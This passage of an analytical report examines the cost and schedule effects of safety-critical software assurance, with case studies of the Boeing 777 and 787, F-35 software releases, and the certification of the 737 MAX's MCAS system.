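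More than half of the shortfall arose because the program grew to about 170,000 lines. For that size, the same COCOMO II formula gives about 1,560 person-months, and the actual effort was only 14% higher. The project's analysts suspected that COCOMO II does not allow for all the reviews and coverage work behind the 71 objectives, but the planners had also left out a multiplier of 1.14 for their compressed schedule. Including it brings the estimate within 1% of the actual effort, although this must be partly luck, since the project badly overran its schedule.

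For 170,000 lines of code with nominal reliability and documentation, the formula gives about 1,010 person-months. The company spent 1.8 times that. Comparing a single real project with a hypothetical one provides weak evidence, but the ratio is close to the consultants' multipliers and well below those of Rockwell Collins.

The project also helps explain the low daily rates at Level A. The team produced about 5 lines per person in an eight-hour day, within Rockwell Collins's range of 3 to 12. (The true rate was lower if the hours exclude the American supplier's staff, which is unclear.) With reliability and documentation set to nominal, the formula still gives only about 9 lines a day, compared with 25 to 64 for Level D. Flight-control software is slow to produce at any level. Its complexity multiplied the estimate by 1.34, and a limit on its running time added 11%. Comparing Rockwell Collins's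 daily rates across levels therefore probably overstates the cost of the level itself.

COCOMO II predicted the timing of the work less well. It assigns 52% of the effort to coding and 31% to integration and tests, but the Brazilian team was largest during verification, with 55 people compared with 45 during coding. A companion formula gives the duration in months as 3.67 × effort^0.32. For 1,257 person-months this is 36 months. The planners cut it to 31, but the project took 54. By the same formula, 1,780 person-months would take about 40 months, so the extra effort explains little of the delay.

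### What large programs have cost per line

Cost per line is a crude measure, but it allows a rough comparison with ordinary software. *Embedded Software Costs $15-$40 per line of code* (2010) gives that range for embedded software in general, with relatively robust and well-designed code at the upper end. Ganssle gives $20 to $40 for everything from requirements to release. At an assumed $100 an hour, Rockwell Collins's figures for lines per day work out to $13 to $32 a line at Level D and $67 to $267 at Level A. Level D would then cost about as much as ordinary embedded software, which agrees better with AFuzion's 15% than with Rockwell Collins's own percentages. Solcept cites a figure from Coverity, a vendor of code-checking tools, that DO-178 certification typically costs $25 to $100 a line.

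Two American programs cost far more than any of these. One was the Advanced Automation System, the FAA's attempt to replace the computers used by air traffic controllers. According to Gibbs, the FAA expected to pay about $500 per line of code, five times the industry average for well-managed work, and ended up paying $700 to $900.

Much of that price was for rework. The DOT Office of Inspector General's *Advance Automation System* (1998) reports that the FAA paid $1.5 billion for hardware and software under the main contract between 1988 and 1994, and estimates that about $1 billion of this was wasted. In the most important part of the system, programmers added, changed or deleted as much code as the whole program contained. Li told Congress in *Advanced Automation System* (1994) that the causes were an overambitious plan, weak oversight and requirements that the FAA kept changing or left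 unsettled. SEBoK's *Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) Advanced Automation System (AAS)* puts the cost of rewriting 150,000 lines after such changes at $242 million, or about $1,600 a line.

The demand for dependability did add to the cost. The FAA wanted key systems to work 99.99999% of the time, which allows about 3 seconds of downtime a year. IBM, the contractor, adopted a very complicated design to achieve this. The FAA later accepted 5 minutes a year in the replacement systems because it judged that the stricter target added unnecessary cost. The $700 to $900 therefore reflects both an extreme reliability target and considerable mismanagement, and nobody has separated their effects.

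The other program is the flight software of the Space Shuttle. *Toyota's Expensive Software* calls it the most expensive code ever written, at about $1,000 a line, a figure it takes from a 1995 book by Alan Davis. C2 Wiki's *They Write The Right Stuff*, which summarises a 1996 article, reports a team of 260 people, a budget of $35 million a year and 420,000 lines of code. At that budget, one year of work would come to $83 a line, 12 years to $1,000 and 20 years to nearly $1,700.

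The price per line thus depends on how many years one counts. The Shuttle first flew in 1981, so many of those years went into maintaining and revising an existing program. NASA also spent $3.2 million a year on independent checks of the software, according to the National Academies, and it is unclear whether the $35 million includes this. A breakdown of the cost by activity would be more informative than a price per line. Simmons, Marchbanks and Quick (1982), in *The Analysis of the Statistical and Historical Information*, separately charted the hours that IBM billed NASA for developing and for verifying the Shuttle software.

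No published study appears to have measured both cost and defects at more than one level, so it is unknown whether spending more at higher levels reduces defects. The Shuttle software had about one bug per 400,000 lines, but there was no cheaper version to compare it with. AFuzion asserts that products developed under DO-178 have 80% to 90% fewer returns, but it does not name the products or say what they were compared with.

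## How assurance work comes to set the delivery date

The Brazilian flight-control program overran its schedule by far more than its extra effort can explain. Assurance work can delay a product out of proportion to its share of the hours, because much of it comes at the end, when nearly everything else is ready.

The critical path is the chain of tasks in which any delay makes the whole programme late. Tasks off that path have some slack. If an aircraft's wing takes twelve months to build and its brake software takes ten, the software can slip by two months without delaying the aircraft. If the wing then slips by six months, the software can be eight months late without delaying the aircraft further. For the same reason, delays with different causes do not simply add up. A manufacturer that names two causes for a six-month delay may have had two six-month problems at once, in which case solving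 only one would have saved no time.

### Why the software is ready last

Software tends to finish late because it depends on decisions about most of the other parts of the system. A team cannot complete the requirements for a brake controller until someone has decided which sensors it reads and how the brakes respond to its commands. If those decisions come late or change, the software is late, even if the programmers work at the planned speed.

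Many faults then appear only when engineers connect the parts. Leveson, who co-wrote the satellite study of MC/DC, explained the difficulty in The Seattle Times' *Computer With Wings* (1995), an investigation of the Boeing 777. Each component may be small and well understood, but together they behave in ways that are hard to predict, so engineers do not know what to test. They have to build the whole system to find out, and by then the programme has used most of its time.

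Each correction takes the team back through earlier work. Suppose (the figures are invented) that one round of corrections takes six weeks: one to find the cause, one to change and review the requirement and the code, three to repeat tests and measure coverage, and one to update the records and load the new version. If testers find three faults in the same week, the team can correct them all in one round. But if the first fault stops the computer from starting, and each later fault appears only once the previous one is corrected, the team needs three rounds, or 18 weeks. Extra staff may shorten a round, but they cannot look for the third fault until the first two are corrected.

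Missing evidence causes a different kind of delay. A team that wrote its code without adequate low-level requirements can't copy them from the code afterwards, because tests based on them would miss the code's mistakes. A reviewer also can't honestly sign for a check that nobody made at the time. If an auditor finds broken trace links at the last of the four audits, the team has to redo the work from the point where they broke, which may take months even if the software appears to run well.

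### How the Boeing 777 kept its date

The 777, Boeing's first full fly-by-wire airliner, had more than 4 million lines of code on 150 computers. Its main flight-control software was 11 months late, but the aircraft entered service on schedule in June 1995.

Boeing had meant to finish the 777's software before the aircraft flew. It agreed with the FAA to build a laboratory where the aircraft's entire computer system would drive the Iron Bird, a full-sized set of wing and tail controls. The laboratory would open in February 1993, suppliers would deliver complete hardware and software by June, and the Iron Bird would make 3,000 simulated flights before the first real one in June 1994. Flight tests would then use finished systems, called "black-label" systems, that Boeing would not change again.

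The laboratory opened on time, but within weeks it was clear that assembling the complete fly-by-wire system would take at least a year rather than a few months. In March 1993 Boeing told the FAA in a letter that the test aircraft would have to fly with "red-label" computers, meaning ones still in development. This moved much of the slow software verification work to the end of the programme, close to the delivery deadline. The final version of the main flight-control software arrived in April 1995, four weeks before United Airlines received the first aircraft.

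The FAA accepted Boeing's reasons for the change. FAA officials and people on the programme said Boeing had argued that the aircraft's many layers of backup meant the new order of work would not matter. Two of the agency's specialists, Jim Treacy and Mike DeWalt, told The Seattle Times that the changes were reasonable and largely followed established procedure. Treacy was less happy about manufacturers fixing a certification date in advance. "Everything else can move but the certification date," he said.

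So assurance did not delay the 777, because the assurance work was changed to fit the deadline. It is harder to tell whether that made the aircraft less safe. A senior FAA official called it the most reliable and safest airliner ever delivered. Littlewood, whose work on software reliability Rushby draws on, doubted that the final software had been tested extensively enough, since even a small change can have catastrophic effects. Boeing declined to be interviewed. The case does show that an on-time delivery is poor evidence that assurance was cheap or easy. Pressure to meet a deadline also played a part in the Boeing 737 MAX, with far worse results.

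### Flight-control software on the Boeing 787

Boeing planned an even tighter schedule for its next airliner, the 787. The first aircraft was to fly in late August 2007 and be certified in May 2008 after nine months of flight tests, compared with about a year for the 777. FlightGlobal, an aviation news service, warned that a delayed first flight might leave only seven months for the tests, which was unheard of for such a complex aircraft.

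In September 2007 Boeing postponed the 787's first flight to between mid-November and mid-December, citing a shortage of fasteners and late flight-control software from Honeywell. Asked which worried him more, Mike Bair, who ran the 787 programme, called the two a "horse race". *Boeing Confirms 787 Delay, Fasteners, Flight Control Software Code Blamed* (Design News, 2007) reports that he blamed the software delay on a bad estimate of the amount of work. He did not doubt that the software would work, describing the job as "basic coding of flight control laws".

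A few days later, Honeywell's finance chief, Dave Anderson, gave a different explanation. He said that integrating the software required stable requirements, and that it would soon be ready now that the definition of the flight-control system was final. FlightGlobal took this to mean that Boeing's design work had run late. The head of Rockwell Collins said at the same conference that Boeing's late design had also delayed his company's cockpit controls, though they still arrived in time for the original first-flight date. Both suppliers had a reason to blame the customer, but their accounts are consistent with each other and with the general pattern in which decisions about everything else delay software.

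Honeywell responded by adding hundreds of people. Boeing's chief executive, Jim McNerney, praised the response. He thought the company could have found the software problems only days or perhaps a few weeks sooner, according to HeraldNet's *Boeing CEO isn’t sweating 787 delays*. But a month later Boeing put off the first delivery by about six months, again listing flight-control software and systems integration among the causes (eWeek, *Boeing Scrubs New Jets Takeoff*, 2007).

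Boeing and Honeywell cited coding, integration and unsettled requirements. These problems would have delayed a careful developer even without a regulator, so none of them was clearly due to certification.

### Brakes that worked

The brakes are the better example of a delay caused by the evidence itself. By the summer of 2008 Boeing expected to fly the 787 in the last quarter of the year. In July Pat Shanahan, who had replaced Bair, told reporters at the Farnborough Airshow that the software controlling the brakes was the newest threat to that date. "It's not that the brakes don't work, it's the traceability of the software," he said, according to Reuters. The supplier had to rewrite parts of the software so that it could verify them for certification.

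Boeing had hired a business that by then belonged to General Electric (GE), that business had hired the engineering company Crane, and a Crane unit called Hydro-Aire wrote the software. Boeing would have to answer to the FAA for whether Hydro-Aire's engineers had kept the trace links. Long chains of contracts like this make it easier for a gap in the records to go unnoticed until someone tries to assemble all the evidence, although Shanahan did not explain when or how Boeing discovered this gap.

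He also did not explain why the team rewrote code rather than completing the records. One plausible reason is that some of the code did more than its requirements called for, or did it in a way that no requirement described. The team could then have removed the surplus or written new requirements, with new reviews and tests, but rewriting a small piece of code from scratch may have been quicker.

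Boeing had flown the first 777s with unfinished software, so it is also odd that the problem threatened the first flight at all. By Boeing's account the brakes worked, so the need for working brakes on the first landing does not explain it. The most likely explanation is the short test programme. If Boeing flew with brake software that it later had to rewrite, it would have to repeat some of the braking tests, and it had set aside no time for that.

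In late October 2008 Boeing announced that all known problems with the brake software were resolved and that the brakes were being tested. The Daily Herald's *Boeing fixes Dreamliner brakes* adds that in May Shanahan had named the brakes as one of the last two problem areas on the aircraft. The rewriting and renewed verification therefore took at least three months, and perhaps five. Nobody has published how many hours or how much money this took.

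The claim that the brakes worked came from Boeing, which had good reason to reassure airlines that had ordered nearly 900 aircraft, and Crane declined to comment at the time. Some months later, apparently early in 2009, Crane announced that in the second quarter it would complete a brake control system that met the original requirements. According to FlightGlobal, Boeing and GE replied that the first version was already complete and "can fly today". All three statements could be true if the first version was good enough for test flights but did not yet do everything in the contract. In that case the software lacked some functions as well as some certification evidence, and the brakes illustrate the cost of certification slightly less clearly than Shanahan's remark suggests.

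The 2009 statements came out of a dispute about money. Crane said that Boeing had changed its requirements for the aircraft in ways that affected the brakes, that the extra development could be expensive, and that it did not have to do the work unless its customer paid. Crane was in talks with GE about who would pay. GE said that the changes were for later production aircraft. The disagreement shows one reason the cost of assurance is hard to find in company accounts. When a requirement changes, engineers have to repeat reviews and tests as well as change the code, and each company in the supply chain has a financial interest in whether that work is described as correcting the supplier's mistakes or meeting a new request from the customer.

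### How much of the 787's delay was software

The 787 first flew on 15 December 2009 (Johnsson, *Boeing’s 787 jetliner makes first test flight*), more than 27 months after the original target. Software caused only part of the delay. The table lists the reasons Boeing gave as the schedule slipped.

| Date | Schedule at that point | Causes named |
|---|---|---|
| September 2007 | first flight moves from August to November or December | fasteners; flight-control software |
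| October 2007 | first delivery moves from May to late 2008 | parts shortages; work out of sequence; flight-control software and integration |
| April 2008 | first flight moves to late 2008, first delivery to the third quarter of 2009 | work that suppliers had left unfinished |
| July 2008 | no change, but little margin left | brake software; unfinished fuselage work; wing parts |
| October 2008 | slipping a further day for each day of a strike | machinists' strike |

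Production was the most persistent problem. Boeing had asked suppliers around the world to build large, complete sections that it would quickly join near Seattle. Many sections arrived without wiring or permanent brackets, according to HeraldNet's *Boeing softens blow, hopes to catch up quickly*, and the aircraft Boeing showed the public in July 2007 was full of temporary parts. In September, about 700 temporary fasteners still had to be replaced. Seattle Weekly named outsourced production as the primary cause of the delay announced in April 2008.

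Some of the production trouble also involved evidence, which suggests that missing records can be as much of a problem for hardware as for software. Boeing had to document how workers had assembled each aircraft and show that it matched the design. When parts arrived in the wrong order, workers departed from the standard sequence and had to record their work by hand. FlightGlobal reported that Boeing had to trace and replace thousands of temporary fasteners one by one because documentation was missing.

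The brake problems cannot have caused much of the final delay, because more than 13 months passed between Boeing's announcement that it had fixed the software and the first flight. A strike that began in September 2008 had already stopped work. Boeing was also strengthening part of the wing during 2008, and Talbot (2010) notes in *A Composite Commercial Jet Takes Wing* that problems emerged in the wing box, the main load-bearing structure of the wing. If Crane had delivered perfect records in July 2008, the 787 would probably still have first flown on the day it did.

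The evidence that flight-control software caused delay is stronger for 2007, when Boeing twice named it as a leading cause. But the aircraft itself was not ready to fly then, and it may have been further behind than the software, in which case the late software did not delay it.

### Thirteen rounds of F-35 software

Software for the F-35, an American fighter built by Lockheed Martin, has been years late even though no civil regulator certifies the aircraft under DO-178C. The American armed forces buy it, and the Pentagon tests it and decides whether it is fit for use.

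The main cause is the Technology Refresh 3 (TR-3) upgrade, which replaces the aircraft's central computers, memory and cockpit displays. Most of the fleet still has the older configuration, TR-2. TR-3 is the foundation for Block 4, a much larger package of new weapons, sensors and electronic warfare equipment. The main figures come from *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter* (2025), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress. TR-3 costs $1.9 billion and is about three years late. The last full estimate for Block 4, from 2021, was $16.5 billion, up from an original $10.6 billion. The Pentagon now expects to finish a reduced version in 2031 at the earliest, five years after the date it first gave for the full package.

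Lockheed Martin delivered 110 aircraft in 2024, all of them late, by an average of 238 days, up from 61 days in 2023. From July 2023 to July 2024 the military accepted no TR-3 aircraft, and Lockheed Martin parked the ones it built. The Pentagon then began accepting them for training, with software that lacked combat functions, and withheld about $5 million per aircraft. By May 2025 it had accepted 174 aircraft on these terms, which would put the total withheld at around $870 million before any releases.

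GAO names TR-3 as the primary cause of late deliveries in 2024, but TR-3 includes hardware as well as software. The new central processor went into production before its design was mature, and a new set of cameras and sensors that detect missiles is still in testing. The software sometimes failed to start, and it had other problems, including failures of the radar and cockpit displays. In February 2025 the last stage of the production line lacked more than 4,000 parts, twice the historical average, and only about 1,600 of these shortages were for TR-3. Software therefore does not account for all 238 days of delay, and software testing accounts for even less.

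The best evidence on F-35 software comes from the Pentagon's independent test office, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), whose annual report became public in March 2026. Its chapter *F-35 Lightning II* describes 30R08, a software version for the older TR-2 aircraft, as "predominantly unusable" for further operational tests during most of the fiscal year that ended in September 2025. Bloomberg Government's *F-35 Software Upgrades ‘Stagnated’ as Jets Fly Iran Missions* (2026) mistakenly applied the phrase to TR-3, whose latest software DOT&E also judged unsuitable for its formal tests.

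DOT&E compares the last three versions for TR-2. A round here is one numbered release that the developers hand over for testing.

| Version | Rounds planned | Rounds needed | Planned release | Actual release | Months from first test flight to release | All planned functions included |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30R06 | 4 | 7 | April 2021 | September 2021 | 13 | yes |
| 30R07 | 3 | 8 | May 2022 | May 2022 | 13 | no |
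| 30R08 | 3 | at least 13 | March 2023 | none by September 2025 | more than 45 | no |

The plan for 30R08 allowed about 15 months from first test flight to release, so the version took at least three times as long as planned. The delay came from the number of rounds, which was more than four times the three planned. The developers completed a round about every three and a half months, faster than the planned pace of one every five months. As in the invented example of the three hidden faults, but on a much larger scale, each new version revealed problems that sent the software back again.

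The F-35 programme released 30R07 in the planned month, even though it needed eight rounds instead of three, by leaving out some of the planned functions. Boeing had kept the 777's date by moving verification to the end. Judging 30R07 by its release date alone would therefore make it look like a success.

Much of the repetition on 30R08 was avoidable. Testers wrote 17 deficiency reports during the year, six of them in the most severe category. Many concerned functions that had worked in earlier versions until developers broke them while changing something else. Engineers guard against this with regression testing, which means repeating old tests after each change to check that existing functions still work. DOT&E concludes that the programme had done too little of it. In February 2024 the operational testers stopped testing 30R08 because of severe deficiencies and instability, and they resumed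 only in October, on a limited basis.

A shortage of places to test the software made matters worse. Lockheed Martin had converted most of the development test aircraft to TR-3, so operational pilots had to help find faults in the TR-2 software. The programme needs to plan and pay for twelve aircraft to have eight suitable ones ready for most formal test missions. The programme also redirected more than $100 million in on-time delivery fees that Lockheed Martin had failed to earn, giving the company the money to improve its software laboratories. Lieutenant General Gregory Masiello, who runs the programme, accepts much of this diagnosis. He told the Senate that the complexity of the software had for years outgrown the capacity to integrate and test it (Masiello, 2026, *Statement of Lieutenant General Gregory Masiello*).

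The F-35 is therefore weak evidence of the burden of certification, although it is a good guide to how complex software delays a schedule. Testers stopped work because the software failed, not because its records were incomplete. Stricter assurance might even have saved time, because trace links help developers choose which tests to repeat after a change, and that choice seems to have gone wrong here. This is only a suggestion, since the Pentagon's report does not describe how Lockheed Martin chose its tests, and complete trace links would not have supplied more test aircraft.

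Formal tests of 30R08 finally began in September 2025. The test office reported that the programme had fielded no new combat capability that fiscal year, but Masiello told senators in the Senate Armed Services Committee's *To Receive an Update on the F-35 Aircraft Program* (2026) that the previous year's upgrade had delivered seven Block 4 functions. The upgrade may have reached squadrons after the fiscal year ended, or the two offices may count differently. Masiello put the total so far at 22 and expected six more that summer. He plans to release software at fixed intervals instead of waiting until a set list of functions is ready. That should make the dates more predictable, though it will not by itself reduce the number of rounds each function needs. In June 2026 the TR-3 aircraft still could not fly in combat, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *GAO Report*.

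## Cost and schedule pressure in the Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing tried to limit how much of the 737 MAX the FAA and the airlines would treat as new. A software function called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) could push the aircraft's nose down without a command from the pilots. Boeing employees planned to present it as an addition to an older system, because calling it new might mean more certification work and pilot training. MCAS later played a central part in two crashes that killed 346 people.

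Much of the evidence comes from the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). The committee's Democratic staff wrote it after collecting about 600,000 pages of records and conducting two dozen interviews. They judge both Boeing and the FAA harshly, but many of their findings rest on Boeing's own emails and minutes.

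### An old certificate and a promise to Southwest

A type certificate is the regulator's approval of an aircraft design. A manufacturer that changes an approved design can apply to amend the existing certificate instead of seeking a new one. Unchanged parts can often stay under older rules, and the FAA can waive a newer rule if it accepts that compliance would be impractical. The FAA first certified the 737 in 1967. The MAX was its twelfth derivative, and the FAA approved the first model, the MAX 8, under an amended certificate in March 2017.

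Airbus was already selling the A320neo, a version of its small A320 airliner with more efficient engines, and Boeing wanted to compete quickly. Industry analyst Richard Aboulafia put the cost of fitting new engines to the 737 at about $3 billion, compared with about $10 billion for a new aircraft. The $7 billion difference covers all design and development work, so it greatly overstates what the amended certificate itself saved.

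One waiver allowed the MAX to go without a crew-alerting system, which displays failures and helps pilots decide which to deal with first. New airliner designs have commonly included such a system since 1982, and the 737 is the only family of Boeing airliners without one. The FAA accepted Boeing's argument that installing one on the MAX would be impractical and too expensive.

Airlines also save money if their pilots can move to a new model without simulator training. In December 2011 Boeing signed a contract with Southwest Airlines that promised a discount of at least $1 million on each MAX if the FAA required such training. By January 2017 Southwest had ordered 200 aircraft and held options on 191 more, so the clause could have cost Boeing between $200 million and nearly $400 million. The MAX's chief project engineer told the House committee that avoiding the simulator was a "design objective".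 In July 2014, two years before the FAA ruled on the matter, Boeing announced that current 737 pilots would not need a simulator course.

In June 2013, Boeing employees met to discuss how to describe MCAS. They wrote in the minutes that emphasising it as a new function might bring "a greater certification and training impact". They decided to describe it as an addition to Speed Trim, an existing function that also moved part of the tail automatically. A Boeing engineer authorised to act for the FAA agreed to the plan.

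### How MCAS worked

The MAX had larger engines than the previous 737, mounted in a different position, which changed how the aircraft handled. Boeing added MCAS to make it handle like earlier 737s, according to the FAA's *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022). A wing stalls and loses lift if its angle of attack, the angle at which it meets the oncoming air, becomes too large. When a sensor showed a high angle, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small adjustable wing at the tail, to lower the nose.

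The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, one on each side of the fuselage, but MCAS used only one at a time. If that sensor wrongly showed a high angle, MCAS lowered the nose even though the aircraft was flying normally. The pilots could raise it again, but MCAS could keep reactivating for as long as the false reading continued. To prevent this, they had to recognise the problem and switch off electrical power to the stabiliser.

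The rule against catastrophic single failures does not cover failures classed as major, so the hazard assessment determined whether MCAS could rely on one sensor. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American air accidents, reported in 2019 that Boeing had classed an unwanted activation of MCAS in normal flight as major. That classification assumed that pilots would react quickly. FAA guidance allowed them four seconds, and Boeing acknowledged in its assessment that taking more than ten seconds to react could be catastrophic.

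In November 2012 a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted activation in a simulator and called the result "catastrophic". Test pilots are unusually skilled, so the result was a good reason to run the test again with ordinary airline crews, or to use both sensors, even though one session cannot show how long an average crew would need. Boeing engineers repeated the finding in at least six internal documents between 2015 and 2018, but the company did not change the sensor arrangement.

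MCAS seems to have done what its requirements specified, but the requirements were wrong. Following the software standards would not have revealed this mistake. Holloway and Graydon point out this weakness in DO-178C.

### More power at low speed

Boeing originally designed MCAS for steep manoeuvres at high speed. In March 2016 two senior managers approved a change that let it act more strongly at low speed, because the MAX had to meet an FAA requirement on how an aircraft behaves near a stall. The change raised the maximum stabiliser movement per activation from about 0.6 degrees to 2.5 degrees. At the same time, the cost of certification and training gave Boeing a reason to draw little attention to MCAS.

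After the change, Boeing did not repeat its analysis of what would happen if one or more parts failed. It also never analysed the case in which one sensor failed and the other then gave false readings, because it had judged that combination extremely improbable, although it considered a slow reaction in that situation potentially catastrophic. The chief project engineer, one of the two managers who approved the change, later told the committee's staff that he had not known MCAS relied on one sensor, that it could activate repeatedly, or that a test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond.

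Within hours of the approval, Boeing asked the FAA to let it remove MCAS from the pilots' operating manual. The FAA officials who agreed did not know about the change. The committee could not establish whether Boeing had coordinated the two decisions.

Some Boeing engineers came close to identifying the danger. One asked in 2015 whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. After a test flight in June 2016, another asked whether repeated MCAS activation was a safety issue. A colleague replied that he did not think so, except that a pilot who kept countering MCAS might gradually end up with the stabiliser badly out of position, which is close to what happened in both crashes.

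### What the FAA knew

| Date | Event at Boeing | What the FAA knew |
|---|---|---|
| November 2012 | Test pilot takes more than ten seconds to respond | No evidence that Boeing told it |
| June 2013 | Employees plan to present MCAS as part of an older function | No evidence that Boeing told it |
| March 2016 | Managers approve stronger action at low speed | Flight-test staff knew; certification engineers and training officials did not |
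| June 2016 | Engineer acting for the FAA raises concerns about repeated activation and false readings | The engineer did not tell it |
| August 2017 | Boeing finds that a warning of disagreement between the sensors does not work on most aircraft | Boeing told it after the first crash, more than 14 months later |

The third row comes from a June 2020 report by the Transportation Department's inspector general. Courthouse News quotes its finding that FAA employees involved in flight tests knew of the change, while those responsible for certification and pilot training did not. AIN's *IG Report Says Boeing Withheld Max Data from FAA* (2020) reports that Boeing had also not submitted documents on the more powerful version. FAA staff concentrated on features they considered riskier, such as the larger engines and the altered landing gear, according to The Nation Thailand's *Boeing minimized to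 FAA the importance of flight control system, report finds*.

In 2019 the Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel of regulators from several countries, examined the 737 MAX's approval at the FAA's request and published its findings in *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019). The panel concluded that the FAA had "inadequate awareness" of how MCAS worked and so could not properly assess Boeing's plans for certifying it (AIN's *Review Panel Faults FAA, Boeing in Max Certification Report* (2019)). It also found that the FAA had assigned too few specialists to the new design (Insurance Journal (2019)).

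The FAA began its first detailed analysis of MCAS in January 2019, after the first crash, and found no breach of the regulations in its draft report. The House committee treats that finding as proof that the regulatory system was flawed, since an aircraft that complied with the rules had crashed twice within five months. The finding also makes the case harder to dismiss as simple cheating. For example, Boeing was not required to share the ten-second result.

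### The crashes and what they cost

On 28 October 2018 a faulty sensor triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight to Jakarta. A third pilot travelling in the cockpit told the crew to switch off power to the stabiliser, and they landed safely. The captain did not record switching off the power in the maintenance log. The next day, MCAS activated more than 20 times on the same aircraft before it hit the sea, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019 another false reading activated MCAS four times on an Ethiopian Airlines flight, which crashed six minutes after take-off, killing 157 people.

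Poor maintenance contributed to the first accident. A mechanic had fitted a refurbished sensor the day before the crash, and Indonesian investigators rejected photographs that were meant to document the repair. The captains in both accidents had more than 5,000 hours on 737s, so inexperience does not adequately explain the crashes. Three crews faced much the same failure, and the only one that landed safely had an extra pilot to diagnose it.

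Between the two crashes, the FAA estimated that an uncorrected MCAS could cause 15 more fatal accidents and over 2,900 deaths over the life of the fleet. The agency let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a correction. It grounded the MAX three days after the second crash, after China, the European Union and Canada had already done so.

The grounding lasted 20 months, according to Aviacionaldia's *New report cites weaknesses in FAA certification of 737 MAX* (2021), although early predictions were for a simple software fix and a quick return to service. Boeing redesigned MCAS to use both sensors and stopped it from activating repeatedly. In January 2020 it also recommended simulator training, which it had spent years trying to avoid. Staff of the Senate Commerce Committee found that Boeing had inappropriately influenced the FAA's new simulator tests of how quickly pilots reacted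 to an MCAS failure.

In January 2020 Boeing estimated that the grounding would cost it $18.6 billion. A year later it agreed to pay $2.5 billion under a deferred prosecution agreement, in which the Justice Department charged the company with conspiring to defraud the FAA but postponed the prosecution. About $1.8 billion of that was compensation to airlines that Boeing had already included in its estimate. Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had misled the officials who set training requirements about the extension of MCAS to low speed. A jury acquitted one of the pilots in 2022.

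The $18.6 billion is about 48 times the largest sum Boeing could have owed Southwest at the minimum discount. Even commercially, saving $391 million was a bad bargain if it raised the chance of such a disaster by more than about two percentage points. The comparison is rough because other airlines also valued avoiding simulator training, which made it worth more to Boeing than the Southwest clause alone, and because the $18.6 billion leaves out most of the harm to the victims and their families.

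### Explanations for the failure

The flawed hazard assessment most directly explains why the aircraft was dangerous. If Boeing had classed an unwanted activation as catastrophic, the rule on single failures would have forced it to change the design. Engineers can make this mistake without cost pressure, and the 2016 reply about repeated activation seems to have been an honest misjudgement. Cost does more to explain why so few people outside Boeing had a chance to correct the mistake.

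The best-documented cost is pilot training. The evidence includes the Southwest contract, the design objective, and an award Boeing gave its technical pilots for their part in obtaining the lower training requirement. The FAA estimated that the approved course would take about two hours on a computer, compared with the 16 hours Boeing had allowed for. In March 2017 Boeing's chief technical pilot wrote of a possible simulator requirement that "Boeing will not allow that to happen". He later persuaded at least one airline not to use a simulator. The goal of limiting training is an obvious motive for leaving MCAS out of the manual, but it does not directly prove that this was the reason.

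It is less clear that the goal led to the choice of a single sensor. In the closest documented parallel, managers rejected a 2013 proposal to add synthetic airspeed, a calculated speed that the aircraft could compare with its measured speed. They objected to the cost and to the possibility that it might lead to simulator training. This makes a similar motive for MCAS plausible but does not show that anyone rejected a second sensor to save money.

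Certification cost is harder to isolate, because it appears in the same phrase as training in the 2013 minutes, and nobody has published an estimate of the extra work a "new function" would have required. The inspector general's second report, in 2021, does support the view that certification cost was an incentive. AVweb quotes its conclusion that FAA guidance did not adequately address new technology in existing aircraft models. If the FAA had examined a new function as closely in an existing design as in a new one, Boeing would have gained little by describing MCAS as an addition to Speed Trim.

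Boeing sought both kinds of saving because it was competing with Airbus. MAX managers kept a countdown clock in a conference room, and in 2012 Boeing cut 2,000 hours from the planned regression testing of the aircraft's electronics. But competition affected the whole aircraft, so it cannot explain why MCAS in particular went wrong.

Delegation weakened a check on this motive, though it did not create it. Rushby defends the practice on the grounds that the engineers acting for the FAA have inside knowledge. At Boeing, at least four of these engineers knew of the ten-second result, but none reported it. In a 2016 internal Boeing survey, 39% of respondents had perceived "undue pressure" and 29% feared consequences if they reported it. The international panel also found evidence of such pressure. The FAA has since returned some tasks to Boeing. The FAA (2026) announced that from July 2026 the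 company could again issue airworthiness certificates for individual aircraft, which is separate from approving a design.

### The crew-alerting deadline

In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which tightened safety assessments and oversight. It also barred the FAA, after two years, from approving any airliner without a modern crew-alerting system. This threatened the MAX 7 and MAX 10, the smallest and largest versions, because Boeing had designed them with the old cockpit and they were still awaiting approval when the deadline arrived. The MAX 8 and MAX 9 were unaffected because the FAA had already certified them.

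Congress relaxed the rule that month. According to the FAA's *Implementation of Required Safety Enhancements on Boeing 737 MAX Airplanes* (2025), it now covers only designs for which the manufacturer applied for certification on or after 27 December 2020, and Boeing had applied earlier for both models. In return, every MAX must have a "synthetic enhanced angle of attack system", which addresses false sensor readings, and a way for pilots to silence stall and overspeed warnings.

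These improvements are narrower than a full crew-alerting system, but they apply to aircraft already in service, which the original rule did not cover. They also keep the cockpits of the four models alike, so pilots need not switch between two ways of receiving warnings. The compromise's weakness was that Congress tied the deadlines to approval of the MAX 10, allowing one year after approval for newly built aircraft and three years for the existing fleet. Each delay to the MAX 10 therefore also postponed the improvements to aircraft already carrying passengers.

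The FAA certified the MAX 7 on 3 August 2026, after what it called almost a decade of review (FAA, 2026). It had required changes to the flight-control software, the crew alerts and the engine anti-ice system, which could overheat the engine inlet. Reuters' *US FAA certifies Boeing 737 MAX 7 in win for planemaker* (2026) attributes the closer scrutiny to the two crashes and to a panel that blew out of a MAX 9 in January 2024. *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 7*, by the aviation consultancy AirInsight, estimates that financing and storing undelivered MAX 7s and MAX 10s cost roughly $99 million a year. Half of the 25 finished MAX 7s had waited more than three years.

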